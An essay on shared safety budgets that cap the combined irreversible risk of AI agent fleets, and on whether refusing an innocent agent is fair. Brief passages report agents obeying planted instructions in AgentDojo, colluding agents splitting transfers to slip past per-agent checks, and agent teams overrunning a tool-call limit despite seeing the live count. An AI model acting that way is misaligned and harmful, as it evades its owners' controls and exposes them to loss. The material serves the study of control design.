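# Restricting One AI Agent Because of What Other Agents Did

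## How a shared safety budget blocks an agent that broke no rule

An AI agent is a program, usually with a large language model at its core, that acts on its own for its owner, the person or organisation that controls it. It may place orders, move money, change software or delete data. Most existing safeguards check an agent's actions one at a time, against a list of what the agent may do and a ceiling on how much. But many permitted actions can add up to a total risk that nobody would have accepted. A shared safety budget addresses this by capping the total risk or harm that a group of agents may create in a given period. Once some agents have used up the budget, the next agent is refused even if it has followed every rule that applies to it.

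*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a company that runs fifty purchasing agents. Each agent handles one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it can order. The company tolerates $250,000 of exposure, meaning possible loss it has no cover for, over a trading day. On an ordinary day the agents buy at different times and exposure stays well below that amount. Then all fifty receive an alert about a supplier's rising prices at once, and it makes sense for each to buy immediately. Each order passes its own size check, but together the orders commit the company to more than a million dollars, a position nobody there approved, and push its exposure past $250,000.

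Slightly earlier, *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposed a budget for such effects in military agents. Each use of a tool receives a score between 0 and 1 for how hard it is to undo, the scores add up, and an agent that reaches its budget pauses until a human authorises it again. In the paper's worked scenario, eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5 each and a collective budget of 25. The individual budgets total 40, so the fleet can reach its collective limit long before any drone reaches its own. If five drones used their full budgets, nothing would be left for the other three. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler consider simple addition adequate where actions are few and humans supervise them, but inadequate for large fleets whose losses can rise together.

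### From the charge to the refusal

Under the irreversibility budget, every action with an outside effect has a charge, the amount by which it reduces the headroom (the part of the budget that no agent has yet used or reserved). Mohammadi and Bindschaedler define the charge as the loss that would remain after all available refunds, cancellations and other remedies. A cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract leave very different losses even when their face value is the same. Since nobody knows the remaining loss in advance, the system uses a cautious estimate that the actual loss should stay below in 95 cases out of 100.

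In the purchasing example, a buyer who has to reverse a purchase loses 25 cents on the dollar on average, but the system charges the 95-in-100 figure, which is 52 cents. A typical order of about $15,000 therefore uses $7,800 of headroom. If none of the $250,000 budget has been used at the start of the day, thirty-two such orders bring the total to $249,600. The system refuses the thirty-third, even if it is identical to the first except for its arrival time.

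The agent cannot influence the charge. A service outside the agent's reach sets it from the tool's specification, and a registry identifies the type of action the agent is attempting from evidence such as which tool made the call. When the registry cannot determine the type, the system applies whichever type that fits has the highest charge. The charges must be roughly right, because a wrong one can undo the protection.

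If the system deducted the charge only after an order had gone through, two agents could both use the same headroom. The design therefore borrows a cycle of three operations from database engineering. The system *reserves* the charge before the agent acts. If the action goes through, the system *confirms* the reservation, and the amount counts as committed. If the agent drops the action, the system *cancels* the reservation and the headroom returns. Successful compensation afterward, such as a refund, also releases the amount.

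The decision to admit or refuse runs over three accounts. One belongs to the agent, one to the workflow (the larger task on which the agent is working) and one to the owner, or "tenant" in the vocabulary of cloud computing. For each account the system tests whether

reserved + committed + new charge > budget.

If the inequality holds for any account, the system refuses the request. If it holds for none, the system reserves the charge in all three accounts. It checks and reserves in a single indivisible step, so no competing request can be processed in between. On one machine, with everything held in memory, a reservation and its confirmation took a median of only 2.6 microseconds. A budget spread over many machines would be slower, because the machines have to agree on the balance before any of them allows an action.

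When an agent has used up its own account, it is refused because of its own conduct. But an agent can also be refused because its owner's account is full, even if the agent's account and the workflow's account have barely been used. In that case, the refusal is entirely due to other agents. Here, a blocked agent is one refused an action that the system would have allowed if other agents had not used up the shared budget.

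Such a refusal does not imply that the action was wrong. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes an operating layer for language-model agents, separates permission from budget. One mechanism grants permission, and the budget only limits how much permitted work may run. In that system too, a charge counts against the agent's own process and every parent process above it, so a very active agent can use up a shared budget that a less active sibling depends on.

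Shared caps of this kind already run with real language models, though they limit money instead of risk. In *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), four sub-agents shared a pool of five cents. Each call reserved its worst-case cost in advance and returned the unused part afterwards. The sub-agents stayed within the cap, spending four cents in total, and made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. This split resulted from the order in which requests arrived, not from anyone's decision. The test covered one deployment with one workload, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how uneven the split usually is.

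### What the cap prevents and what it costs

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated the purchasing fleet 300 times, with and without the shared account, to measure its effect. Each run lasts 1,000 time steps. In calm conditions, each agent has a 0.0005 probability of proposing a purchase at each step, which produces about 25 proposals across the fleet. After the price alert, the probability rises to 0.05 for fifty steps, adding roughly 125 proposals. Ordinary demand alone typically uses about 85% of the budget, leaving little room for the extra proposals.

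With only individual limits, the fleet's exposure exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times the tolerated amount. With the shared budget, it never exceeded the tolerance and settled near 0.48 times that amount. Individual limits were enough for ten agents, but under them exposure reached 9.7 times the tolerance with two hundred agents and 48 times with a thousand. The shared budget held exposure near 0.48 times the tolerance at all of these fleet sizes.

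The figure of 48 comes from a simulation that kept the tolerance at $250,000 while the number of agents rose from fifty to a thousand and exposure rose twentyfold with it. The result describes an owner who keeps adding agents without revising how much it is prepared to lose. It does not mean that each agent becomes more dangerous in a larger fleet. The simulation does show that limits on individual orders, however well they work, do not account for the orders' total.

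The figure of 0.48 is the average loss, 25 cents on the dollar, divided by the 52 cents the system charges. When the account is full, the losses that follow therefore average a little under half of what the company was willing to bear. This means the system refuses agents when, in hindsight, there was usually room left, as a blocked agent's owner might well point out.

Responding to harm after it is observed is too late if the harm can't be undone. One control tested was a circuit breaker, which stops the whole fleet once observed losses reach the tolerance. Losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when they were observed instantly, but at 2.2 times when observation was delayed by fifty steps, which was hardly better than having no shared control. A cap on irreversible harm therefore has to block actions beforehand, based on an estimate, so it will sometimes block actions that would have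 done no damage.

A shared budget can block a considerable amount of work. With the budget set equal to the tolerance, all ordinary requests before the alert went through, but only 14% of the burst did. More troubling, the burst used up the budget, so ordinary requests were blocked until it was due for renewal. An agent that ignored the alert and tried to place a routine order later in the day would be blocked, even though it had contributed nothing to the surge.

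An owner can reduce this blocking by changing the size of the budget, though only within limits. A budget set at half the tolerance still let through 93% of routine traffic. One set at twice the tolerance left more room for bursts, but exposure exceeded the tolerance in up to a third of the runs. Another remedy is to let a human authority approve a fixed number of extra actions. With fifty such approvals per period, the flow of requests after the burst recovered to 93%, but exposure rose by $75,000, all of it recorded as a deliberate choice. Giving workflows separate sub-budgets also helps.

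These results come from a simulated company, and the paper reports two biases in them. The simulation probably overstates the starvation because it included no refunds, which in practice would return some headroom. It also overstates the safety because its charges were correct by construction.

The simulation also assumes that agents react alike to a common trigger, and there is some behavioural evidence for this. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public test suites for agents. In AgentDojo, testers plant a hostile instruction in material that an agent will read. On average, 84% of the agents that encountered the same planted instruction took the same outside action, although their users had given them different tasks. In τ-bench, the task predicted the action far better than the individual agent did. This is less surprising, because the "fleets" there were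 repeated attempts at the same task. The AgentDojo result is stronger evidence, but it concerns deliberate attacks, not triggers like a price alert.

### One owner or several

All fifty purchasing agents belong to one company. When the system refuses the thirty-third order, the company forgoes a purchase but avoids a loss it would have borne itself. The company chose the cap, and it can raise it or shift unused allowance from one product line to another. A department head may be annoyed by the refusal, but any dispute stays within the company.

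Shared limits like this are common in ordinary computing. According to *Rate limits*, part of Anthropic's technical documentation, the AI company's limits on the use of its models apply to a customer's whole organisation, and the customer can set further limits for each workspace. At AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, all the functions in a customer's account in one region share a default limit of 1,000 simultaneous executions. Customers can set controls on individual functions so that a surge elsewhere in the account does not slow down the critical ones. Few people would call it unjust when one of a customer's programs uses up capacity that another needs.

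Adding one more account above the owners' accounts would extend the same check to agents that act for different companies. This small technical change matters a great deal morally, because the company that loses a purchase would no longer be the one that gained from the headroom.

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012) argue in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* that the moral weight of gains and losses depends on whether they fall on the same person. Someone who accepts a loss now for a larger gain later is compensated by that gain, but there is no such compensation when one person bears the loss and another enjoys the gain. Their argument concerns the welfare of persons, so it applies to companies only through the people who own them, work for them or depend on them. It still explains why "the fleet as a whole is safer" is a satisfactory answer to someone who owns the whole fleet,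 but an incomplete one to an owner whose competitor used the allowance.

Different owners cannot count on their agents behaving differently either. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that agents from separate firms may converge on the same strategy without collaborating, because their underlying models are similar and learned from overlapping data. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated with each other than two weaker models from the same company. Whether this holds outside simulated markets is an open question. If it does, an owner who chooses a different supplier from everyone else may still have agents that request headroom at the same time as all the others.

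*Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Fernandez, 2026) distinguishes agents from the actors who control them and measures how much each actor receives in total, because counting agents is not enough when several owners are involved. One of its theorems concerns two agents with different owners that submit the same number of permissible requests, one slightly earlier than the other. If there is just enough capacity for one agent's requests and the system serves them in order of arrival, the early agent gets everything and the late agent gets nothing, even though every decision was correct. Auditing each refusal separately and finding no fault therefore does not show that the division between owners is acceptable. The example assumes a tighter capacity limit than Fernandez's general definition, which would leave room for both agents' requests.

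### A spent budget is different from a ban

The difference between a spent budget and a ban on a class of agents matters for judging the restriction, though an owner whose agent has stopped working may not care why.

When a shared safety budget runs low, it blocks any action whose charge exceeds what is left. A smaller action by the same agent may still pass, and the restriction ends when the budget period does. The restriction is not a judgment of the agent's type, maker or reliability. A ban, by contrast, covers every member of a class, such as all agents built on a certain model, whatever they ask to do and however much of the budget remains. It lasts until someone lifts it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a device that suspends a whole class of agents a kill switch, and treats the authority to use it as the holder's right. Someone has to decide to use that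 right, whereas a budget applies automatically once someone has set its size.

A shared safety budget can have the same effect as a ban on everyone. When very little of the budget remains, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's system may freeze all outside actions for the rest of the period. An owner will object to a ban by saying that its agent is unlike the ones that caused the trouble. That objection doesn't apply to a spent budget, because the freeze doesn't assume the agents are alike. The owner would instead complain about how much of the budget other agents received. Actual bans and pauses depend mainly on evidence and authority, and they offer little guidance on how to divide a limited budget.

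### Four agents and 100 units

Suppose four agents, each with a different owner, share a safety budget of 100 units of risk per day. Agents A, B, C and D request 10, 30, 60 and 100 units. Each request is within the agent's own limits, has its risk measured accurately, and would fit within the budget on its own. Together, the requests total 200 units, twice the budget.

Suppose the requests arrive in alphabetical order. A, B and C receive all they asked for, which uses exactly 100 units, and D receives nothing. If D arrives first instead, it takes the entire budget and A cannot get even 10 units. The system applies the same rule and the cap holds in both cases. The outcomes are equally safe and differ only in which agents are restricted.

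How to divide the burden is a question of fairness. *How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) starts from the philosopher John Broome's formula that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. A claim here is a duty owed to the claimant. In the paper's example, Romeo owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40 left. The two claims are equally strong, so it is fair to pay each man half of what he is owed, 10 to Abram and 30 to Benvolio.

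The formula is purely comparative, so payments of 5 and 15 would satisfy it just as well, even though Romeo would keep half his money. Wintein and Heilmann therefore add an absolute side to fairness, which requires the distributor to satisfy claims as far as possible without giving anyone more than they have a claim to.

Headroom fits this scheme imperfectly. Abram is owed his 20 regardless of who else is owed money, which Wintein and Heilmann call an absolute claim. It is hard to see why anyone would owe D 100 units of risk on those terms, unless D's owner had bought a guaranteed allowance. The claims of A, B, C and D are closer to what Wintein and Heilmann call notional claims, where each claimant is due a part of the whole and its size depends on the others' claims. The duty to hand out all 100 units is also weaker than the duty to pay out all of Romeo's 40, because unused headroom is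 risk that nobody has imposed on people outside the group, whereas money Romeo keeps is an unpaid debt. The formula doesn't determine what makes one claim on headroom stronger than another. It might be need, early arrival, payment or a clean record, and much of the disagreement about blocked agents is about which of these should count.

Legitimacy concerns whoever imposes the limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes it as the right to rule or, on another view, the justification of coercive power. John Rawls held that a legitimate institution can be unjust but that a just institution is always legitimate. Philip Pettit allows that an institution can also be just but illegitimate. If all four agents' owners freely joined a scheme and agreed to its rules, the scheme may have the right to refuse D even if it divides the 100 units poorly. If C's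 owner instead took control of the common account and divided the headroom evenly, the other three would have no complaint about their shares, but they could still question C's owner's right to divide it.

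## The case for restricting only the agents that caused the risk

When A, B and C have used all 100 units of the shared safety budget and the system refuses D, D's owner can complain that other people's agents created the risk, so only those agents should be restricted. This complaint rests on the everyday principle that people are responsible only for their own actions.

Lewis (1948), in *Collective Responsibility*, held that nobody can be responsible "in the properly ethical sense, for the conduct of another", and he counted this among the ethical principles he was surest of. He was writing three years after the Second World War, when people were arguing about the guilt of ordinary Germans, and he called collective responsibility a "barbarous notion". He argued mainly that it destroys moral distinctions. If everyone is implicated in everyone else's acts, praise and blame fall on all alike,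 and what any one person chose no longer matters morally.

Lewis made no exception for people who act together. His example is a burglary involving a habitual thief, a reluctant novice, an acquaintance who supplied information, someone who covered the escape and a receiver of the stolen goods. Lewis saw this as many crimes rather than one, and held that each person's guilt is "strictly proportionate to his part in the joint undertaking", even though people may say loosely that all five share the responsibility.

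Lewis accepted that a teacher who cannot find the culprits may punish the whole class, and that states may impose sanctions on a whole nation, although most of the people who suffer are innocent. He saw such measures as ways of getting something done and denied that they make the innocent guilty. His principle therefore rules out blaming D for what A, B and C did, but does not, without further argument, rule out stopping D.

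According to Feinberg's *Collective Responsibility* (1968), a person is normally liable for harm only if they caused it or contributed substantially to it, their conduct was faulty, and the fault is what connects the conduct to the harm. D does not meet the first condition because it has not acted yet, and A, B and C do not meet the second because everything they did was allowed. None of the four is liable by this standard, which is a difficulty for the view that the restriction should fall on the agents at fault.

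The law sometimes drops the requirement of fault. People who blast rock or keep wild animals must pay for accidental damage however careful they were, and employers must pay for their employees' negligence. Feinberg accepted such arrangements but insisted that they can transfer only liability, not guilt. He also defended the medieval English system in which neighbours guaranteed each other's conduct and all paid a fine if an offender among them escaped. He thought this kind of criminal liability could be justified only where the group was already close-knit, professional policing was impossible, everyone expected the arrangement, and members had some control over each other. Companies that share a safety budget would usually not meet these conditions, because they may be competitors, they cannot control each other's agents, and policing is already done through a central account.

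International law contains a strict version of the principle. Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians in wartime, prohibits collective penalties and forbids punishing a protected person for "an offence he or she has not personally committed". *Concomitant Prohibitions* (Serralvo, 2022) explains that the ban covers administrative sanctions as well as criminal sentences, that it holds even in an emergency, and that an occupying power cannot justify a breach as deterrence. A court may still convict several people for one crime if it determines each person's responsibility separately. Collective punishment is a war crime, according to *Collective punishments*, an entry in the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Article 33 protects people in the hands of an enemy power, so it does not apply to companies whose software is refused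 a transaction. It is useful here because lawyers have had to work out what counts as a punishment.

### Punishment and prevention

Prevention, unlike punishment, does not presuppose fault. Police may keep a lorry off a bridge that is already carrying its maximum load, even though the driver has broken no law. If refusing D is like keeping the lorry off the bridge, then D's innocence is no objection to refusing it.

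Anyone who wants to punish a group can call the punishment a precaution. According to Just Security's *Closing Loopholes Across Time* (2026), the ICRC's 2025 commentary on the Convention treats a measure's purpose as the "decisive criterion" for whether it is a collective punishment. A measure can qualify even if it is otherwise lawful and does little damage, as when an authority withdraws permits it had no duty to grant. Officials seldom admit to a punitive purpose, so under the commentary it is inferred from their statements, the circumstances, and whether the measure continued after its security purpose had ended. The article proposes also counting harm out of proportion to the stated purpose as evidence.

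Refusing D passes these tests. The system would refuse D whether A, B and C had behaved well or badly, and the refusal ends when the budget renews the next day. Suspending D for a month after an incident would fail the tests if the budget renews daily, and so would blocking actions whose charge easily fits the remaining headroom. Either measure would look like a sanction, whatever the operator called it, and D's owner could fairly invoke Lewis.

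Quarantine is a closer comparison than the bridge because it can impose serious hardship on innocent people. Health authorities confine people who were exposed to an infectious disease before anyone knows whether they carry it. Writers on public health ethics generally accept this provided that the danger to others is real, no milder measure is sufficient, the authorities explain their reasons, and the public supports the people it confines.

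The comparison with quarantine partly weakens the complaint of D's owner, because a person in quarantine may endanger others through no fault of their own, and so may D. D had no part in creating the existing 100 units of risk, but its own action would add another 100. The comparison also supports the complaint, because quarantine normally applies to everyone with the same exposure, whereas the budget let A, B and C act and stopped D because it came last. D's owner can accept that some agent had to be stopped and still question why it was D.

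People in quarantine have a claim to food, medical care and perhaps lost wages, because most of the benefit of their staying home goes to others. By the same reasoning, D's owner is owed at least an explanation and a prompt end to the restriction, and there is a case for compensating the lost business. The owners of A, B and C are the natural people to pay, because their agents used the headroom. They could owe compensation even if they did nothing wrong, as under the rule for blasting rock.

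An owner whose agents used no headroom that day is in a different position. *Causation and Liability* describes the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about a man who freely and knowingly injures himself and then looks to an uninvolved person to bear the cost. She argued that nothing about that other person "marks his pockets as open". The case is only partly similar, because D's owner did not bring the loss on itself, but an uninvolved owner could reply in much the same way.

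### A separate allowance for each agent

The design that best fits the principle divides the budget in advance, so that no agent can use another's share. If each of the four agents receives 25 of the 100 units, the day ends as follows.

| Agent | Requested | Granted | Left unused | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 60 | 25 | 0 | 35 |
| D | 100 | 25 | 0 | 75 |
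| Total | 200 | 85 | 15 | 115 |

No agent can now lose its allowance because others acted first. However, 15 units sit idle while three agents are short, and five of those units would have covered everything B still needed. B's owner will no longer complain that another agent used the headroom, but may well object to leaving it unused.

The table assumes that an agent can carry out part of its request. If each request is a single action that can't be split, the system refuses B, C and D, and the group uses only 10 of its 100 units. Small allowances therefore restrict agents that act rarely but on a large scale the most.

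The principle also doesn't determine how large each allowance should be. Somebody had to choose 25 units for each agent rather than, say, 5, 15, 30 and 50, and that choice cannot be based on fault because no agent has acted yet. Once the allowances are fixed, it is easy to tell which agents exceeded theirs, and those agents have broken a rule in the ordinary sense.

An experiment in *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) offers some evidence on whether agents need such a division or would keep to a common limit if they could see how much of it remained. Heng used a task from TeamBench, a test suite for teams of AI agents. Each team has a planner, an executor and a verifier, which share a limit of 20 calls to the tool that runs commands. Heng ran the task five times under each arrangement, with the same language model throughout.

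Without any control, all five teams exceeded the 20-call limit, making between 57 and 72 calls. When Heng showed the agents the live total, the median fell from 70 calls to 29, but four of the five teams still went over. A guard that refused any call after the twentieth held every run to exactly 20, blocking between 1 and 32 further attempts. The guard did not noticeably reduce the quality of the work, with an average task score of 0.874 with it and 0.860 without it.

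In a follow-up, Heng gave the executor a quota of 14 calls and the verifier a quota of 6. No team exceeded the limit in five runs. The teams with quotas also did better work than those with the guard, averaging 0.960 and fully completing the task in four runs instead of two. That comparison is weak because the runs with the guard had to satisfy a sign-off requirement that Heng had switched off for the runs with quotas. The results do support the conclusion that either kind of enforcement kept teams within the limit and that information alone did not.

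The evidence is limited because the experiment used one model with five runs per arrangement, and its budget counted tool calls, not harm. The agents exceeded the budget even though they worked for the same team and had no rivals competing for the remaining calls. It would be surprising if agents with competing owners showed more restraint because they could see the balance. The success of the quotas is harder to generalize, because Heng could fit quotas of 14 and 6 to the two roles in a known task, whereas nobody knows in advance how much headroom several companies will need.

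In 27 runs from an earlier round of the same study, Heng found that a guard made no difference because it counted entries in an internal ledger, while the real limit applied to commands. The teams issued between 22 and 67 commands against a limit of 20. Allowances would have failed in the same way if they had counted the wrong thing, and so could any other design in which a central service sets the charges.

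### Allowances that overlap

An owner can give the parts limits that add up to more than the limit on the whole. This keeps some of the protection of separate allowances while leaving less headroom unused. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tried two versions of this in their simulated purchasing fleet.

In the first version, one workflow went rogue and drained the common account, and an innocent workflow beside it achieved only 48% throughput. When the simulation limited any one workflow to 60% of the company's budget, the innocent workflow's throughput rose to 89%, and the company's total stayed within its limit. With a budget of $250,000, the rogue workflow could use at most $150,000, which left at least $100,000 for the others. On a quiet day, a busy workflow could still use more than half of the budget without asking for permission.

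The second version was a defence against colluding agents. The attackers tried to move $1.5 million by splitting it into transfers small enough to pass each agent's own checks. Individual limits alone let all of it through, while the shared budget let through $459,000. Capping each agent at 5% of the budget cut that to $200,000. The company's overall limit held even against forty colluding agents.

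Such a ceiling also restricts honest agents. Five per cent of the purchasing company's budget is $12,500, which at a charge of 52 cents on the dollar covers a purchase of about $24,000. That is less than half of each agent's $50,000 order limit, so the ceiling would block many otherwise permitted orders, even when none of the budget has been used. Fifty ceilings of $12,500 also add up to two and a half times the budget, so on a busy enough day some agents would still be blocked because of what others had done.

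Both results concern cases with a wrongdoer, a rogue workflow in one and colluding attackers in the other. Lewis's principle is most persuasive in such cases, and containing the wrongdoer spared the innocent most of the burden. The simulation is less encouraging about the price alert described earlier, where every agent had a good reason to buy.

### Exempting the innocent afterwards

Instead of dividing the budget in advance, the operator could keep a shared one and restrict only the agents that used it up. Google's rules for software releases are close to this. Its engineers set a reliability target for each service and call the permitted shortfall an error budget. A service with a 99.9% target that receives a million requests in four weeks has an error budget of 1,000 failures.

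Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, an appendix to Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, sets out model rules for a game service. If the service has exceeded its error budget for the previous four weeks, all changes and releases stop, except fixes for security problems and the most urgent bugs. Because other teams' failures can also use up the budget, what the service's team must do next depends on the cause. The team must work on reliability if its own bug or procedural error caused the service to exceed the budget. It may keep working on features unrelated to reliability if the outage began in another team's service and that team has stopped its own releases to fix the problem.

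The freeze applies whatever the cause, so this wording does not exempt the innocent team. That team may go on developing features only if the team at fault has stopped its own releases, and it cannot release those features until the service is back within its target. Thurgood adds that the policy is not meant as a punishment. This fits the distinction above, because the blameless team is subject to the precaution but not to the extra duty that follows from fault. Disagreements about how to calculate the budget go to the company's chief technology officer.

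A second Google policy goes further. In *Applying the Escalation Policy*, Tipton and Bramley (2018) imagine that another team's faulty release makes half of a service's requests fail for an hour. The outage uses 70% of the service's thirty-day error budget, and ordinary background errors push the service over the limit. The engineers can still allow releases if they judge that this kind of fault is rare or that they have guarded against it well enough. If nobody can find the cause of an identical outage, feature releases stop after a week and normally stay stopped until the outage is more than thirty days old. Whether releases continue therefore depends less on who was to blame than on whether the engineers understand the problem and expect it to recur.

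Google can be this lenient because its error budget records failures that users have already suffered. Letting a team that didn't cause those failures release new code adds some risk, since changes account for roughly 70% of outages by Thurgood's figure, but engineers can usually reverse a bad release. A shared safety budget, by contrast, caps harm that may be irreversible. If the system exempted D because A, B and C had used the headroom, the day's total would reach 200 units, twice the cap. To protect D without breaking the cap, the operator has to reserve headroom for it before the others begin. That reserve is an allowance, and any units D doesn't use sit idle.

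### When no single agent is the cause

The main objection to restricting only the agents that caused the risk is that often no single agent caused it. This can happen when harm begins only once the agents' combined total passes a threshold. Heng gives the simplest case, in which two agents share a budget of 10 and each spends 6. Each spend is valid when checked against the full budget, but together they exceed it.

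Under a common test of causation, a person's act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In Heng's case, removing either agent reduces the total to 6, so each is a cause. Suppose a third agent also spends 6. The total is now 18, and removing any one agent leaves 12, which is still over the limit. By this test, none of the three caused the breach, although the overspending has grown from 2 to 8.

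The test is just as unstable for A, B, C and D. Without D, the other requests total exactly 100, which is within the budget, so nothing goes wrong. Without A, B or C, the total is still 190, 170 or 140, so D appears to be the only cause. But if the agents had made the same requests under a budget of 95, A, B and C would have exceeded it without D, and no agent would count as a cause.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, most philosophers would probably assign responsibility in proportion to each member's contribution, much as Lewis did with the burglars. Michael Zimmerman objected with a case in which several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle. If responsibility depends on the size of the contribution, each person becomes less responsible whenever another joins in, which seems wrong. He therefore held each willing participant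 fully responsible. Applied to a shared budget, his view would make every agent that used headroom answerable for the whole overrun, so it couldn't be used to single out the agents that caused it. His view also fits the purchasing agents badly because, unlike them, the people pushing the boulder are doing something wrong.

Defenders of individual restriction have a better reply when nobody knows where the threshold lies. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200 units, each unit adds half a percentage point to the probability of harm. A's 10 units add five points and D's 100 add fifty, regardless of the order in which they act. Each agent therefore makes its own contribution to the risk, even if any resulting harm cannot be attributed to one agent alone. Measuring these contributions in practice is a separate problem.

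The strength of the objection also depends on the kind of harm. In the purchasing company, every order adds its own share of expected loss, and the $250,000 threshold is only the point at which the company no longer wants to bear more. The objection is much stronger for a system like a power grid, which runs normally up to a certain load and then fails.

Knowing what each agent contributed may not be enough to decide which agents to restrict. The purchasing company's budget covers only thirty-two of its thirty-three identical orders, but a rule based on contribution would treat all thirty-three alike.

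## The case for restricting the whole group

If all thirty-three orders contributed equally to the risk, the operator could restrict all the agents behind them. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson defended this kind of measure in *Collective Sanctions*, published in the *Stanford Law Review* in 2003. Liptak reports in *Is the group responsible for the individual's crime?* that Levinson held that an authority may punish a group's members simply because they are well placed to find, watch and restrain the offenders, and because the threat gives them a reason to do so. Levinson did not claim that everyone in a group is guilty of what one member does.

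Threatening to restrict the whole group can save the operator the cost of an investigation. Suppose the operator of the four-agent budget would have to spend $3,000 to find out whether C really needs its 60 units. B's owner, who does business with C's owner every day, could find out for $200. The operator announces that if requests exceed 100 units again, the next day's budget will be 80. If that cut would cost B's owner $1,000, checking on C is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of a cut by more than 20 percentage points. The operator then doesn't have to pay for the check and may never have to make the cut. But A's owner benefits whether or not it helps, so each owner would prefer that another did the checking.

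The threat could also work because an offender who cares about the other members may hold back to spare them (Chapkovski, 2021, *Strike one hundred to educate one*). Competing companies can't rely on much of this concern for one another.

Levinson also responded to the objection that people should answer only for their own acts. He told Liptak that it was "not so obvious" that the people punished are truly innocent, since some of them could have stopped the offender and did not. The law professor George Fletcher replied that a duty to help does not justify every means of enforcing it. Liptak's example is the Pakistani Army's threat to demolish houses in a town unless its elders handed over 72 wanted men. In *Of Sinners and Scapegoats*, Dillbary and Miceli (2023) treat the size of the punished group as something the enforcer chooses, along with the severity of the punishment and the probability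 of detection. They find that many enforcers who use collective sanctions act from self-interest or bigotry. They also criticize earlier writers for praising mutual monitoring while mostly ignoring its harm to innocent people.

### What the members must be able to do

Levinson's reasoning applies only to groups whose members can watch each other and can influence or expel anyone who misbehaves. Borrowers at Grameen Bank, which lends to small groups, fit this description well because each member guarantees the others' loans and can put pressure on anyone who falls behind. In Liptak's example, a grandmother lost her public housing because her grandson sold drugs from the apartment, and it is less clear that she could have stopped him. The legal historian Adriaan Lanni studied ancient Athens, which sometimes punished whole groups. According to *Lanni on Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens*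 (2016), the Athenians saw such sanctions mainly as a practical tool, but the self-policing explanation fits boards of magistrates better than most other cases.

The owners of A, B, C and D may meet none of these conditions. Boats under a shared limit on bycatch, the unintended catch of other species, can at least see each other at sea, but a company cannot normally see what a competitor's agent is doing and has no power to change its instructions. An operator could partly make up for this by publishing every charge and letting the owners vote to exclude a member. But published charges may reveal business plans, and companies might vote to exclude a member because it competes with them.

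Levinson also argued that if a group has enough solidarity, its incentives are the same whether the sanction falls on one member chosen at random or on all of them equally. If the four owners pooled their profits, refusing D would give all four a reason to restrain C. But they do not pool them. The owners of A, B and C have already had their headroom and lose nothing when the system refuses D, and C's owner may even gain a customer. Refusing whichever agent comes last is therefore a poor group sanction, because it puts no pressure on the agents that used the budget. To work as Levinson intended, the restriction would also have to reach A, B and C, as a smaller budget the next day would.

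### When the group turns against the enforcer

Even a group that can police itself may use that power in ways the enforcer doesn't want. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn modelled groups in which an outside authority punishes everyone if any member breaks its rule. Without the sanction, every member would rather break the rule, and doing so harms nobody else in the group. The threat of group punishment gives members a reason to pressure each other, but they can use that pressure either to enforce the rule or to organise resistance to the authority (summarised in Oliver 1993, *Models of Collective Action*).

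The outcome depends on how strong the outside sanction is, how cohesive the group is, and how the authority combines collective with individual punishment. Compliance is more stable when the sanction is strong, control takes little effort, and members have real power over each other. Cohesion can therefore help either side. Heckathorn also found what he called hypocritical compliance, where members make others obey while still breaking the rule themselves. In many of his groups, this division of labour was permanent.

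The owners in a shared budget resemble Heckathorn's groups in one respect. The budget limits harm that may fall largely on outsiders, so all the owners might prefer a looser limit. If the operator punished them together, they could agree to understate their charges or to keep quiet about each other's. Dillbary (2021), in *The Case Against Collective Liability*, warns of the same danger in court cases, where group liability can encourage people who know who the culprit is to stay silent, lie or plot with others to lie.

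The owners also differ from Heckathorn's groups because they compete for headroom. *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms* (Kitts, 2006) simulated groups whose rewards ranged from independent to zero-sum, where one member's gain is another's loss. Social pressure supported the common good under many conditions but worked against the official incentives under others. Rivalry gives owners a reason to watch each other, which helps the operator, but also a reason to make false accusations.

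Heckathorn thought that very small groups police themselves best. Oliver reworked Heckathorn's equations and found that the best group size grows as detection becomes less likely, especially when the probability of detection falls below one in ten. An operator who divides a large platform into pools of three or four owners therefore cannot assume that smaller is always better.

### Testing group punishment in the laboratory

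Chapkovski ran one of the few direct experiments, with 108 participants at Columbia University in groups of three. In each of fifteen rounds, every participant received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid half a token to every member, so contributing raised the group's total earnings but lowered the contributor's own. A computer had a one-in-three chance of checking each group. If it found a contribution of 10 tokens or fewer, it took 7 tokens from only the offender in some groups and from all three members in others. In half of the treatments, participants could also spend their own tokens to reduce another member's earnings.

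| Treatment | Mean contribution | Contributions below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Offender fined, no peer punishment | 8.20 | 47% |
| Whole group fined, no peer punishment | 8.06 | 51% |
| Offender fined, peer punishment allowed | 11.35 | 31% |
| Whole group fined, peer punishment allowed | 10.03 | 36% |

If Levinson's argument is right, group fines should do best in the last row, where members can discipline each other. They did worse there than individual fines, by a statistically significant margin. Most participants thought group fines unfair, and people who rated their regime as less fair contributed less. One advantage of group fines was that offenders caught under them tended to comply in the next round, while offenders who had paid alone contributed even less than before.

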